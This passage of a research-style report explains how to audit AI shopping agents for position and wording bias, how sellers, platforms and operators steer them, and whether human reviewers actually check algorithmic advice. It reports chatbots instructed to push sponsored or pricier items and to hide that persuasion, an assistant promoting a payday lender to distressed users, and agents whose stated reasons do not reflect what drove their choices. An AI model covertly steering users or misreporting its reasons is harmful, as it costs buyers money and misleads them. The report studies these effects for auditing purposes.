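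In a separate test, the researchers left the listings unaltered and shuffled their order 1,000 times per category. Claude chose the Fitbit Inspire watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Two of the eight staplers never sold. Order cannot explain why some products were chosen so much more than others, because every product appeared in every position. If an agent keeps buying the same brand, the cause may be its model's preference. That preference could also reduce the variety of what people buy if many of them delegate their shopping to the same model.

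Those position preferences can change abruptly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release during the study, the office lamp and toilet paper that the model chose most often both changed, although the listings had not. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the official release favoured the top. Between early August and late September 2025, Gemini's preference for the top row grew with no change in the model's name, while the preferences of Claude and GPT-4.1 barely changed.

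Sellers can influence an agent's choices by rewording their listings, even if their position in the list doesn't change. Allouah's team had GPT-4.1 rewrite the title of one product in each category, using only features the product had, and ran the same 200 shuffles before and after. The product's share of sales rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three quarters of the product-buyer pairs showed no significant change, but a few gains were large. A new title for a desk mat put "Large", "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" near the front and raised its share by 22 points with GPT-4.1, but by only 2 points with Gemini, a gain that could have been chance. When an agent's choices shift from one week to the next, an investigator therefore needs to compare the wording of the listings as well as their order.

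The researchers also repeated the main experiment with a plain text list instead of the image. Position still mattered, so the effect did not come only from the way models read pictures. The odds that Claude would choose a product were 7.5 times as high when it was listed first as when it was listed eighth, while Gemini favoured third place.

Telling the agents to ignore position didn't stop it from affecting their choices. With the image, the instruction didn't significantly change the position effects for Claude or GPT-4.1. With the text list, it weakened the effects, but Claude and GPT-4.1 still clearly preferred first place. Adding that the user was price sensitive did more, and GPT-4.1 no longer favoured first place over last in the text list, presumably because it had a clearer basis for choosing.

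### Two products and seventeen models

Cherep and colleagues tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. Their software, ABxLab, sits between a website and an agent and changes the pages before the agent receives them. Each agent had two product pages open in separate browser tabs and had to put one product in the cart. The two products came from the same category and had fairly similar prices. In some trials the researchers used pairs with equal ratings, and in others they made the prices equal as well.

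The order of viewing had a statistically significant effect on only four of the 17 models when ratings and prices could differ, but on 13 when both were equal. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect grew from 2 percentage points to 47, in favour of the product it viewed second. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o Mini each showed an effect of 50.5 points, so they chose the product they viewed second about three times in four. GPT-4.1 Nano instead chose the product it viewed first about 96% of the time. It did almost the same when the ratings differed, so the better rating had little effect on its choice. Order made no significant difference for GPT-5 and o3 when ratings and prices were equal.

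For comparison, 30 people each made 50 choices between products whose ratings and prices could differ. Order changed their choices by 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. Cherep and colleagues conclude that agents are more susceptible than people on every measure, but their evidence on order is weak. They didn't test people on products with equal ratings and prices, where the agents' order effects were largest. In the trials given to both people and agents, four of the 17 models had order effects smaller than 4 points.

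By contrast, another experiment found low position bias in most models and higher position bias in people. The experiment, reported in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), a paper mainly about agents that copy one another, had people and agents choose from randomly ordered lists.

### Very long lists

An agent can take in a much longer list than a shopper would read, but *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found that long lists increased the influence of order. The researchers gave language models questions with one right answer and between 5 and 160 options, and extended some tests to 640. The tasks included ranking documents and diagnosing patients. As the number of options grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose answers from the early part of the list.

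Lin and colleagues measured the effect of position by putting the right answer in different places while keeping the wrong options the same. The model picked the right answer less often the later it appeared, and this penalty grew with the length of the list. The pattern remained when they reversed the numbers attached to the options, so a preference for low numbers can't explain it. Text length can't explain it either, because padding the question with irrelevant material did not produce the same decline. They found instead that once a strong wrong option appeared early, later options were less and less likely to displace it.

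One remedy for the effect of order is to split the list into small groups and then compare the winners. Another is to shuffle the list several times and combine the answers. In a test with 160 options, each raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Shuffling can therefore reduce the effect of order as well as detect it, though it takes more computing time.

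Most of the models tested were small and openly available, although accuracy also fell for a stronger commercial one. The tasks also differ from shopping, where several kettles may suit the buyer equally well. The results are more relevant to an agent searching a long list for the one part that fits a particular machine.

### Results that favour the agents

Wadi and Ma are more optimistic in *Does Rank Still Matter?* (2026). They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models and compared the results with data on human shoppers. They also varied the models' reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts.

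The study separates inspecting a listing from choosing it, much as the examination model separates looking at an item from liking it. Agents searched more extensively than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings lower down, but the effect was smaller for agents. Agents, unlike people, were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. This resembles a known weakness of language models, which tend to use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at either end.

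Position affected which listing models chose mainly at low reasoning effort. Some models were less likely to choose listings in the middle, and more reasoning effort reduced this effect in all of these models. Wadi and Ma suggest that when people delegate their search, the details a listing displays may matter more than its position.

One possible reason effort helps is that it leads agents to search more. The GPT-based agents in *DeepStress* (2026) searched far more at high effort than at low. In *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents with more effort available could devote more of their reasoning to finding, interpreting and checking information, and less to drawing conclusions from what they already had. An agent that looks at every option can't miss one because of its position, although order may still affect how it compares them.

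### Why the results differ

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the same position bias has a large effect on close choices and a small one on easy choices. Suppose a page has only two products, one directly above the other. The estimates for Claude Sonnet 4 in ACES imply that if the products are otherwise equal, Claude would pick the upper one 77% of the time, so swapping them would change each product's chance of being picked by 55 percentage points. If one product's rating is 0.8 of a star higher, Claude would pick that product 99% of the time from the top row and 94% from the bottom, a difference of about 6 points. Position adds the same amount to a product's score in both cases.

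The largest effects that Cherep and colleagues found therefore apply to choices between nearly equal options. Testing an agent on identical kettles will show whether it has a position bias, but will exaggerate how much that bias affected a choice between unequal ones. To explain a real purchase, an investigator has to shuffle the products the agent saw.

The way products are presented can reverse the direction of the bias. In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the top row and, in the text list, first place. In ABxLab, with ratings and prices equal, both favoured the product they viewed second, Claude Sonnet 4 by 24 percentage points and GPT-4.1 by 14. ACES presented all the products at once, while ABxLab's agents read one page after another, so they had seen the second product more recently. This could plausibly explain the reversal, but the two experiments also gave the agents different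 instructions.

Reasoning effort probably explains part of the disagreement too. Allouah and colleagues tested models without reasoning, arguing that shoppers want quick answers, and Wadi and Ma found position effects mainly at low effort. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, which both reason before answering, still had order effects of more than 40 points in ABxLab when ratings and prices were equal.

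Newer models can also show the bias. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4.1 Nano, but the December 2025 revision of the ACES paper still found strong position effects. Most of the models tested date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the published figures are a poor substitute for testing the agent in question.

An estimate of how much position matters in one setting can be badly wrong in another. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates a market and assumes that position influences agents eight to ten times as much as differences in quality and price do, which could be reasonable for near-identical goods. In ACES, however, a rating advantage of a quarter of a star was enough to offset being in the bottom row for all three models.

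### What to record about the agent

A shuffle test is only as good as the record of the original choice. An investigator should try to obtain:

- the exact model version and the date, since Gemini's position bias changed even under the same name;
- the reasoning effort and any setting that controls randomness;
- the full instructions, including whatever the user said about price, brand or quality;
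- every query the agent sent and every list it received, in order, with the prices, ratings, tags and wording of the time;
- the form in which it read each list, and how much it could see without scrolling;
- the options it opened, the sequence in which it opened them and any notes it kept between steps;
- the final action.

A test should reproduce the user's instructions with particular care. Cherep and colleagues found that a single sentence saying the user was on a tight budget could make price dominate the choice and suppress most other influences. If the original instructions included such a sentence and the test omits it, the test may show an order effect that was absent from the original purchase.

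Companies also withdraw old models, after which outsiders can no longer test the agent that made the choice. Its successor may behave differently. The preview version and official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured opposite rows, so testing the official release would have misled anyone investigating a purchase by the preview version. If a dispute seems likely, the investigator should run the test while the model is still available.

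### Why the agent's own explanation is not enough

Agents usually give reasons for their choices, and the main ACES instructions required them to do so before buying. Suppose an agent says it bought kettle A for its high rating and fair price. If kettle B is identical, those reasons apply equally to B, so even if they are true, they can't explain why the agent chose A over B.

With real products, the investigator can test the agent's explanation by swapping the order. If the agent then buys B and praises its large capacity, neither the rating nor the capacity determined the choice on its own. If it keeps buying A wherever A appears in the list, and stops when A's rating falls, the explanation has some support.

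Allouah and colleagues read the explanations agents gave when they failed to choose a product that was identical to the others except for being cheaper or better rated. Some agents had treated all the products as the same, some had noticed the better product but bought another without saying why, and some dismissed a low price as a "display error" or said they preferred the "standard" price. The researchers do not list position among the kinds of explanation agents gave, although their experiments show that it strongly affected what agents bought. Agents told to ignore position still favoured certain places, so an agent's statement that it ignored position is weak evidence that it did.

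A company that keeps only the visible messages may also have no record of how its agent compared the options. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* reports that when reasoning is switched on, an agent interprets its results much less in those messages and more in the separate reasoning text. That text can help, but it too needs checking against what the agent does when the order changes.

Looking inside the model doesn't easily show whether the order of the options affected its choice. Lin and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it produces an answer. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the options, and another small model, Phi-4-mini, gave more to the later ones, but both chose mostly from the early part of the list.

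Explanations are still worth reading because they can reveal mistakes unrelated to order. If an agent writes that all eight kettles cost the same when one is cheaper, it has misread the page, and the investigator should check the image it received before blaming the ranking.

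## Checking whether a seller or platform steered the choice

A shuffle test can show that order changed a choice, but not whether anyone intended that. A shop may list a kettle first because its model predicts that most visitors will like it, or because the shop earns more on that kettle. Steering means changing what a chooser sees to make them more likely to pick an option that benefits whoever made the change. To establish steering, an investigator has to find out who stood to gain and what they controlled, then measure how much the change affected what people chose.

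### Who can steer, and with what

Sellers write their own listings and can cite reputation signals such as sales figures or expert endorsements. The platform decides the order of the list, awards badges, sells advertising slots and chooses when each part of the price appears. If the buyer uses an AI assistant, the company that runs it (the operator) gives it standing instructions that the buyer doesn't normally see. One company can play several of these roles. Amazon, for example, runs both a shop and Rufus, an assistant that recommends products.

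An operator can steer a recommendation without changing the ranking. In a small simulation in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), an assistant asked a simulated shopper one question about their preferences. A separate model then recommended one of two products based on the answer, without knowing which product had a sponsor. When Li told the assistant to ask about the sponsored product's advantage and leave out the rival's, the sponsored product's share of recommendations rose by 30 percentage points. A milder commercial instruction changed nothing. Anyone who audited only the second model would have found it impartial. The AI search company Perplexity has sold sponsored follow-up questions but has reportedly phased them out, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

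### What a seller's words are worth

Allouah and colleagues found that rewording a product's title could raise its sales to agents. But a rise in sales is a poor measure of a cue's strength, because agents can't choose a product more often if they already choose it every time. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (October 2026) avoids this limit by expressing each cue's strength as an amount of money.

The tester takes two products that match on price, rating and specifications, adds a persuasive sentence to one, and asks the agent which it would recommend. Across trials, each product carries the sentence equally often, and the product with the sentence is listed first half the time. The tester then raises that product's price. The sentence's price-equivalent is the premium at which the agent picks the product only half the time.

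At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with a claim of high sales in every trial. The claim had a price-equivalent of 12.9%, or about $17 on a $130 product. GPT-4o also chose the product with a neutral factual sentence in nearly every trial at equal prices, but a premium of about 2% cancelled that sentence's effect. A tester who only counted how often GPT-4o chose each product would have thought the two sentences equally powerful.

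These are the price-equivalents for headphones:

| Model | High sales | Very high sales | Expert endorsement | Few left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 21.4% | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.4% | 14.0% | 8.4% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 1.8% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.8% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.4% | 15.1% | 14.0% | 0% |

When a model still prefers a product with a persuasive cue at a much higher price, the cue may be strong or the model may pay little attention to price. Amazon's Nova Micro preferred the product with a sales claim even at more than double the price. But it also chose the more expensive of two identical products 44% of the time when the price difference was 10%, so its result reflects inattention to price more than the strength of the claim.

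The same experiment also measured the effect of order. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of trials, and in about 65% when the added sentence gave it little information. Being listed first offset a price premium of at most 3.2% for the highly price-sensitive models and 14% for GPT-4o mini. The seller's strongest claims therefore influenced GPT-4o more than the platform's control over order did.

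The exact percentages are less reliable than the ranking of cues. The test used only six pairs of headphones and six of coffee machines, and rewording the task changed the larger figures by up to 8 points. A high price-equivalent doesn't show that the agent made a mistake, since a product with many buyers may well be better.

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) tested praise that makes no checkable claim, to separate persuasion from information. The praise appeared in a registry, a directory where agents look for software tools, such as a weather service, and where each provider writes its own description. In the main experiments, two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, chose between two tools at a time. Wang preregistered these experiments, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

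In the preregistered results, four kinds of praise together raised a tool's chance of being picked by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini. Adding a checkable specification raised it by 28 points with nano. When the two descriptions were identical, both models picked the first tool about 72 points more often than the second. In three subject areas Wang had held back for a final check, the combined praise still added 35 and 31 points, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. Wang treats these results as provisional until independent raters have checked the phrases.

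Other findings came from analyses that Wang added after seeing the data, so they are weaker evidence. With praise, nano picked a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the job in 51% of trials, up from 16% without it. Neither model picked a tool that lacked the required region or language. Showing limits as separate data fields, with no sales text, raised nano's correct choices from 49% to 88%.

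Wang's estimates also explain why providers may all use praise even if none ends up better off. Suppose two equal tools each get half of the requests. With nano, praise multiplies a tool's odds of selection by about 23, so a provider who adds it gets 23/24 of the requests, or 96%. If the other provider adds praise too, both return to 50%. If one of them then removed it, that provider's share would fall to 4%, so both have reason to keep it. A directory full of praise may therefore show only that its providers compete.

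### When a platform favours its own offers

A platform gains from ranking its own goods higher, or goods on which it earns a higher commission. Competition lawyers call the first practice self-preferencing. The European Commission's 2017 decision against Google concerned how Google displayed its own shopping service more prominently than rival services. Such cases are difficult because a platform's own product may also be the best one for the buyer.

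An experiment can remove this difficulty by choosing the favoured products at random. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) built nine mock marketplaces and wrote requests for which exactly one product was best. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a promotional version, with the same products, prices and request. The promotional version used eight common commercial techniques, including sponsored placement, preferential ranking and costs revealed late, to promote randomly chosen products that were never the best. Across five model families, agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral version and 17.3% of the time in the promotional version.

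Per 100 tasks, the agents bought the wrong product about 83 times with steering and 21 times without it. At most 21 of those 83 purchases would have gone wrong anyway, so steering caused at least 74% of them. The 74% figure applies to all eight techniques together. With GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, preferential ranking alone cut correct purchases from 100% to 75%, and sponsored placement alone cut them to 63%.

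Prominence also affected whether agents bought a product after opening its page. In a separate test, agents opened one inferior product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, agents opened its page in all 60 runs and bought it in 48. Position had no such effect on Expedia's customers after they clicked. An investigator therefore can't rule out steering by showing that an agent opened the better product's page.

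### What an operator's instructions can do

In *The price of advice*, Zac and Gal (2025) tested an operator's influence on people spending real money. They gave 265 participants 15 euros each to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and let them keep whatever they didn't spend. They randomly assigned each participant to use ordinary search, ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer people towards more expensive items within the budget.

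All three chatbot groups spent more than the search group, and the increase was largest with the steering version, at more than one euro on average. The clothes did not have better Amazon ratings, which Zac and Gal used as a rough measure of quality. Participants did not detect the manipulation, although those who used a chatbot reported less trust and found the task harder than those who searched.

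Ordinary ChatGPT and Gemini raised spending without being instructed to. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the chatbots' preference for established brands, whereas Amazon's search tends to favour best sellers. The extra euro therefore overstates the effect of the instruction. We would measure that effect by comparing the steering version of ChatGPT with the ordinary one.

A larger experiment separated the effect of an assistant's persuasion from that of its ordering. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book and secretly made a random fifth of the catalogue "sponsored", so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. With a search engine that moved sponsored books towards the top, people picked one 22.4% of the time. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but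 described them neutrally, they did so 26.8% of the time, and the difference from the search engine could have been chance. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, the rate rose to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of those participants reported noticing any bias. When it also had instructions to hide the persuasion, 40.7% picked a sponsored book and 14.6% reported noticing bias.

### Profiting together without an agreement

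Platforms and sellers can both profit from an agent's biases without discussing it. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, from January 2026, simulates this with six sellers, one platform and one shopping agent. The platform learns by trial and error how much weight to give sellers' payments when it ranks products. Sellers learn separately how much to pay and how aggressively to word their listings. The buyer's benefit is the quality of the purchase minus its price.

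When only the platform learned, buyers lost 27.0% of the benefit they got from an honest ranking. When only the sellers learned, buyers gained 9.6%, because better sellers earned more per sale and could spend more on promotion. The two effects add up to a loss of 17.4%, but buyers lost 37.1% when everyone learned at once. Payments moved worse products into the positions the agent favoured, where sellers' wording also had more effect. Sellers' tactics did serious harm only when the platform ranked entirely by payment, so the platform is the obvious place to intervene.

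This result comes from a simulation, and it depends on the assumed size of the agent's biases. The simulated agent scores a product by adding 0.15 times its quality, subtracting 0.30 times its price and adding bonuses for such things as position. The best product has a quality of 0.90 and a price of 0.49, and the worst has 0.20 and 0.32. Quality and price together therefore put the best product ahead by only

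0.15 × (0.90 − 0.20) − 0.30 × (0.49 − 0.32) ≈ 0.05

while first place adds 1.30 compared with fourth. An agent this indifferent to quality is easy to exploit, and the real agents in ACES gave ratings much more weight.

In the simulation's own checks, the extra harm from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points in the main version to 10.6 when the agent gave quality three times as much weight, and to 0.7 when the agent had no biases. The simulation shows how separate decisions could combine to harm buyers, so the lack of an agreement between seller and platform doesn't prove that neither exploited the agent. The simulation doesn't measure how much buyers are losing now.

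### Signs of steering and how to test them

Ordinary optimisation also moves products up and down the rankings and rewrites listings, so a change alone is weak evidence of steering. Testing each of the following signs requires a comparison in which only the suspected influence changes.

| Sign | Test | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The favoured products share an owner or pay a higher commission | Rank the same catalogue without using ownership or commission, and compare the choices | The platform's own goods may arrive faster or suit buyers better |
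| A listing wins through praise or reputation claims | Move the claim to a rival listing and find its price-equivalent | The claim may be true and useful |
| The assistant's advice favours its operator | Run the same model on the same requests with and without the operator's instructions | The model may already prefer those products |
| The assistant asks only about the sponsor's strengths | Substitute a neutral question | The question may reflect what buyers usually care about |

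An agent can make a bad purchase without being steered. In the neutral marketplaces of Li, Epperson and colleagues, agents failed to buy the best product 21% of the time. The researchers also found that when a request named two equally important preferences, the agent usually bought the inspected product that was best on the first one. A buyer who mentioned weight before battery life could therefore get a light laptop with a poor battery.

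*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) uses an economic model to show that even an honest shortlist can leave some buyers worse off. Suppose a shopper would choose an excellent kettle over a poor one. An assistant with access to more products shortlists the excellent kettle and a middling one. These two are closer in quality than the original pair, so the price difference stands out more, and the shopper buys the middling kettle even though the saving isn't worth the loss of quality. This can happen when the assistant has ranked both kettles accurately, and even when the excellent one has become cheaper.

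Technical faults can hide steering or imitate it. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment in which AI travel assistants with sponsors could recommend a sponsored flight or one that was about half the price. The first attempt found sponsored recommendations in only 4.7% of trials, although the original results implied about 65%. The model that graded the answers had run out of space before giving a verdict, and the software recorded every answer as "unclear". *TourMart* (2026), an audit method for AI travel agents, checks for refusals, repetitive messages and other faults before attributing a difference to steering.

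These tests can establish an effect on choices, but not whether it was intended. Evidence of intent is more likely to come from the operator's instructions, commission contracts and the company's records of which versions it tried and why it kept one. For example, it would be strong evidence of intent if a shop tested two layouts and kept the one that sold more of its own kettles, even though buyers returned more of them.

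### Whether competition and informed buyers limit the gain

People often reply that steering can't stay profitable for long, because buyers will learn to protect themselves or move to a better assistant. Maier and colleagues found that buyers can protect themselves with little effort by first asking for a neutral comparison table. Once they had corrected the faults, ten openly available models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, but only 1.0% when the user first asked for the table.

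Improving the agent also helps. Despite steering in the mock general store, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product 52% of the time at low reasoning effort and 90% at high effort. But with 2,112 products to search, it failed in all 50 attempts even at high effort, because it stopped on the first of 88 pages of results. Requiring it to settle the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying raised its success rate on this larger search to 80%.

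Agents could also put more pressure on platforms. *The User Asks, Platforms Compete* (2026) describes a market in which people tell their own agent what they need before choosing a platform, so platforms must compete for their attention. This pressure depends partly on buyers recognising a better service. In an experiment reported in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), people were willing to pay for a better recommender but underestimated how much they could gain from it.

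Disclosure protects people less than the reply assumes. In the e-book experiment, a warning and a "Sponsored" label reduced the persuasive chatbot's success only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could have been due to chance. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and learning that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the choice did not reduce its influence. Labels may work better on AI agents. In an exploratory test by Wang, a "Sponsored" label lowered the promoted tool's share by 26 to 34 points with four of five models.

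The buyers who most need these defences may be the least able to use them. When a user described financial distress, the two OpenAI models that Maier and colleagues tested promoted a payday lender in all 200 trials. A buyer who has not noticed the steering has little reason to ask for a comparison table, even though asking takes only one sentence.

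## Testing whether a human reviewer decides independently of the machine

A company accused of steering or another fault in a ranking can often reply that a person made the final decision. In hiring this is usually true. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But a person's approval doesn't show that their judgement affected the result. To test that, an investigator has to find out what the person would have decided if the machine had recommended something else.

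### Changing the recommendation

The test works like the shuffle test, except that the recommendation changes instead of the order. Reviewers judge the same cases with no recommendation, with a neutral one, and with one biased towards some options for reasons unrelated to merit. The cases without a recommendation show what reviewers decide alone. The cases with a neutral recommendation show whether having any recommendation changes their behaviour, for example by making them read less carefully. Any further change under the biased recommendation comes from its bias.

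Since a recruiter can't judge Jonas twice with fresh eyes, chance decides which recruiters see a recommendation for him and which see his file without one. Then

influence = share who approve him with the recommendation − share who approve him without it

If 70% of recruiters interview Jonas when the software recommends him and 30% do when it doesn't, the recommendation's influence is 40 percentage points. An influence of zero means the recommendation makes no difference on average, while 100 points means it determines the decision regardless of which recruiter signs off.

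When reviewers see the advice also matters. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites two studies in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its advice before making a provisional judgement rather than after. A test should show the advice at the same point as in the real process. An employer can also ask reviewers to write down a provisional decision before they see the machine's. This may make them more independent, and it leaves a record of what they would have done alone, which investigators otherwise have to estimate.

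### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of a machine's recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The rate alone does not show whether a reviewer decides independently, though companies may cite it as evidence that their reviewers think for themselves, and critics may cite a low rate as evidence of rubber-stamping.

Suppose a manager reviews 1,000 recommendations and rejects 20, an override rate of 2%. If the software made 20 mistakes and the manager found them all, the review was perfect. If it made 200, the manager missed at least 180.

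Planting errors can distinguish a good machine from a passive reviewer. Imagine 200 recommendations, of which the tester has deliberately made 20 wrong:

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Good recommendations rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 of 20 | 4 of 180 | 10% |
| Ben | 2 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 10% |

Ana catches most of the errors. Ben rejects good and bad recommendations equally often, so his review adds nothing, although his override rate is the same as hers. (The tester must of course withdraw the planted errors before anyone acts on them.)

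This method needs cases with a known right answer, and many decisions have none. For example, nobody can say for certain which of two good students a university should admit. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, proposes measuring "algorithmic sensitivity" in such settings. Changing the machine's recommendation also works without a right answer, but it can't show whether the machine's influence made decisions better or worse.

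Frequent disagreement doesn't mean that review is working, either. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and so detained more people. Those judges decided independently, but the paper argues that they generally did so badly.

### An experiment with biased hiring advice

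Wilson and colleagues tested biased recommendations on 528 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants screened applicants for 16 occupations, half well paid (such as nurse practitioner) and half poorly paid (such as housekeeper). In each scenario they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three applicants to interview.

Two of the five applicants were white men, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Names and membership of student and ethnic associations signalled their race. The researchers gave these four work histories that other raters had judged about equally good. The fifth résumé described experience in a different occupation, to catch participants who weren't paying attention. With three places to fill, anyone who avoided the fifth applicant had to choose two from one group and one from the other.

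The first scenario had no recommendations. The next three, in random order, had neutral, moderately biased and severely biased ones. The researchers simulated all of this advice. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés, while the severe version recommended applicants from only one side. After exclusions, 1,526 scenarios remained. The table gives the estimated share in which white applicants got two of the three places:

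| Recommendations | Machine favoured white applicants | People did, well-paid jobs | People did, poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74–77% | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 24–26% | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white applicants | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% | 14% |

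Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and other applicants at similar rates, and the gap between 41% and 54% could be chance. When the recommendations were biased, participants favoured the same group as the machine. Reversing a severe bias changed the result by 81 percentage points for well-paid jobs and 71 for poorly paid ones. In every 100 scenarios with a well-paid job and a severe bias towards white applicants, about 90 shortlists favoured them. At most 49 of those would have done so without advice, so at least 41 depended on it.

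Participants copied moderate bias almost exactly but departed from severe bias in 9% to 15% of scenarios. Wilson, the lead author, concluded that people accept a machine's bias unless it is obvious. People may resist obvious bias less than this suggests, because inattention can produce the same figures. If a fifth of participants ignored the advice and split evenly between the two sides, while everyone else followed it, participants would depart from the bias in 10% of scenarios even if nobody had noticed it.

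Some participants took an implicit association test before screening applicants, and others took it afterwards. This timed sorting task, common in workplace bias training, measured how closely they associated racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first raised the selection of applicants who defied racial stereotypes by about 13%. The University of Washington announced this as a 13% drop in bias, but the data don't support so firm a claim, because only the overall pattern was statistically significant and none of the individual comparisons was. Participants' test scores didn't predict their choices, so if taking the test first helped, a simpler reminder about stereotypes might work as well.

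Even people who thought little of the advice followed it. Among participants who rated it as poor, advice severely biased against white applicants cut the chance of favouring them for well-paid jobs by about 45 percentage points. Participants who called the advice unimportant shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 when it went against them. These exploratory results suggest that asking reviewers whether they relied on the machine is no better a test than asking an AI agent why it chose a product.

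The experiment probably overstates the machine's influence when one applicant is clearly better. When applicants are equally good, a reviewer can follow the machine without choosing a worse one. Position likewise matters most when the kettles are identical. The results therefore apply best to close calls like the one between Marta and Jonas. A firm can still do serious harm if its close calls always go the same way. Advice also sometimes prevails when options are unequal. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* cites experiments by Banker and Khetani (2019) in which advice pushed people into plainly inferior choices.

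The participants also had less reason to take care than a recruiter. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work and would never meet the people they chose. In 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios, they picked the unqualified applicant, and the researchers discarded those scenarios. Since the machine never recommended that applicant, this removed some choices that went against its advice and may have made participants look slightly more likely to follow it. The scenario without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could affect comparisons with it. However, comparisons with the neutral scenario give similar results for well-paid jobs.

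### Judges and caseworkers at work

*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that experiments with online workers often miss what real decision-makers know and how their institutions work. Research in courts has found more mixed results for human review.

American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to score the risk of releasing people before trial. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges who received the PSA's recommendations followed them 70% of the time. But *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes a randomised trial in which giving judges the PSA had little overall effect on their decisions. Both findings can be true if the judges would usually have reached the same decisions without the score, so an investigator who had only the 70% figure could badly overestimate the PSA's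 influence.

The same paper summarises work by Stevenson and Doleac, who found that in Virginia, high risk scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges were lenient with young defendants who had high scores, and they used the scores less over time. A test in the first months would therefore have overstated the scores' later influence, and a test of only older defendants would have missed the leniency.

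*Man and machine* describes research on 62 judges, a few of whom made better decisions than the algorithm recommended. They seem to have made better use of information outside the score. For example, they were less likely to release defendants whose cases involved aggravating conditions or violent charges. The sample is small, however. In a laboratory study by Green and Chen, which the review also covers, people with algorithmic advice predicted better than people without it but worse than the algorithm alone. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a 2022 paper cited in *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), describes another case of people correcting a score.

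There is less evidence on working recruiters. The pymetrics researchers noted that applicants from the bottom half of a ranking sometimes reach the shortlist, so recruiters don't always follow the ranking. But this doesn't show how often a different ranking would have changed their decisions. An employer could measure that by randomly varying which near-equal applicants its software recommends. *Discretion in the Loop* suggests that such field studies should also record the algorithm's outputs and how people interpreted and used them.

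### Time, volume and what reviewers never see

A reviewer needs time to disagree with the machine. The average pymetrics position has 2,404 applications, which would take 40 hours to read at one minute per résumé. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified applicant because real screening is about that fast.

Reviewers of military targets can have even less time. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes an Israeli intelligence source who spent 20 seconds on each target proposed by Lavender, a system used in Gaza, and who said they added nothing beyond "a stamp of approval". The US military's Maven targeting software can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to a former head of the agency that runs part of it. If 20 people split the work of checking them, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

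Investigators should therefore measure how long reviewers spend on each case and compare it with how long a real check takes. If verifying an address takes five minutes and every logged approval took 15 seconds, nobody verified the address. Longer times are weaker evidence that a reviewer did the check, since the reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. A better test is to give randomly chosen reviewers more time and see whether they catch more of the planted errors.

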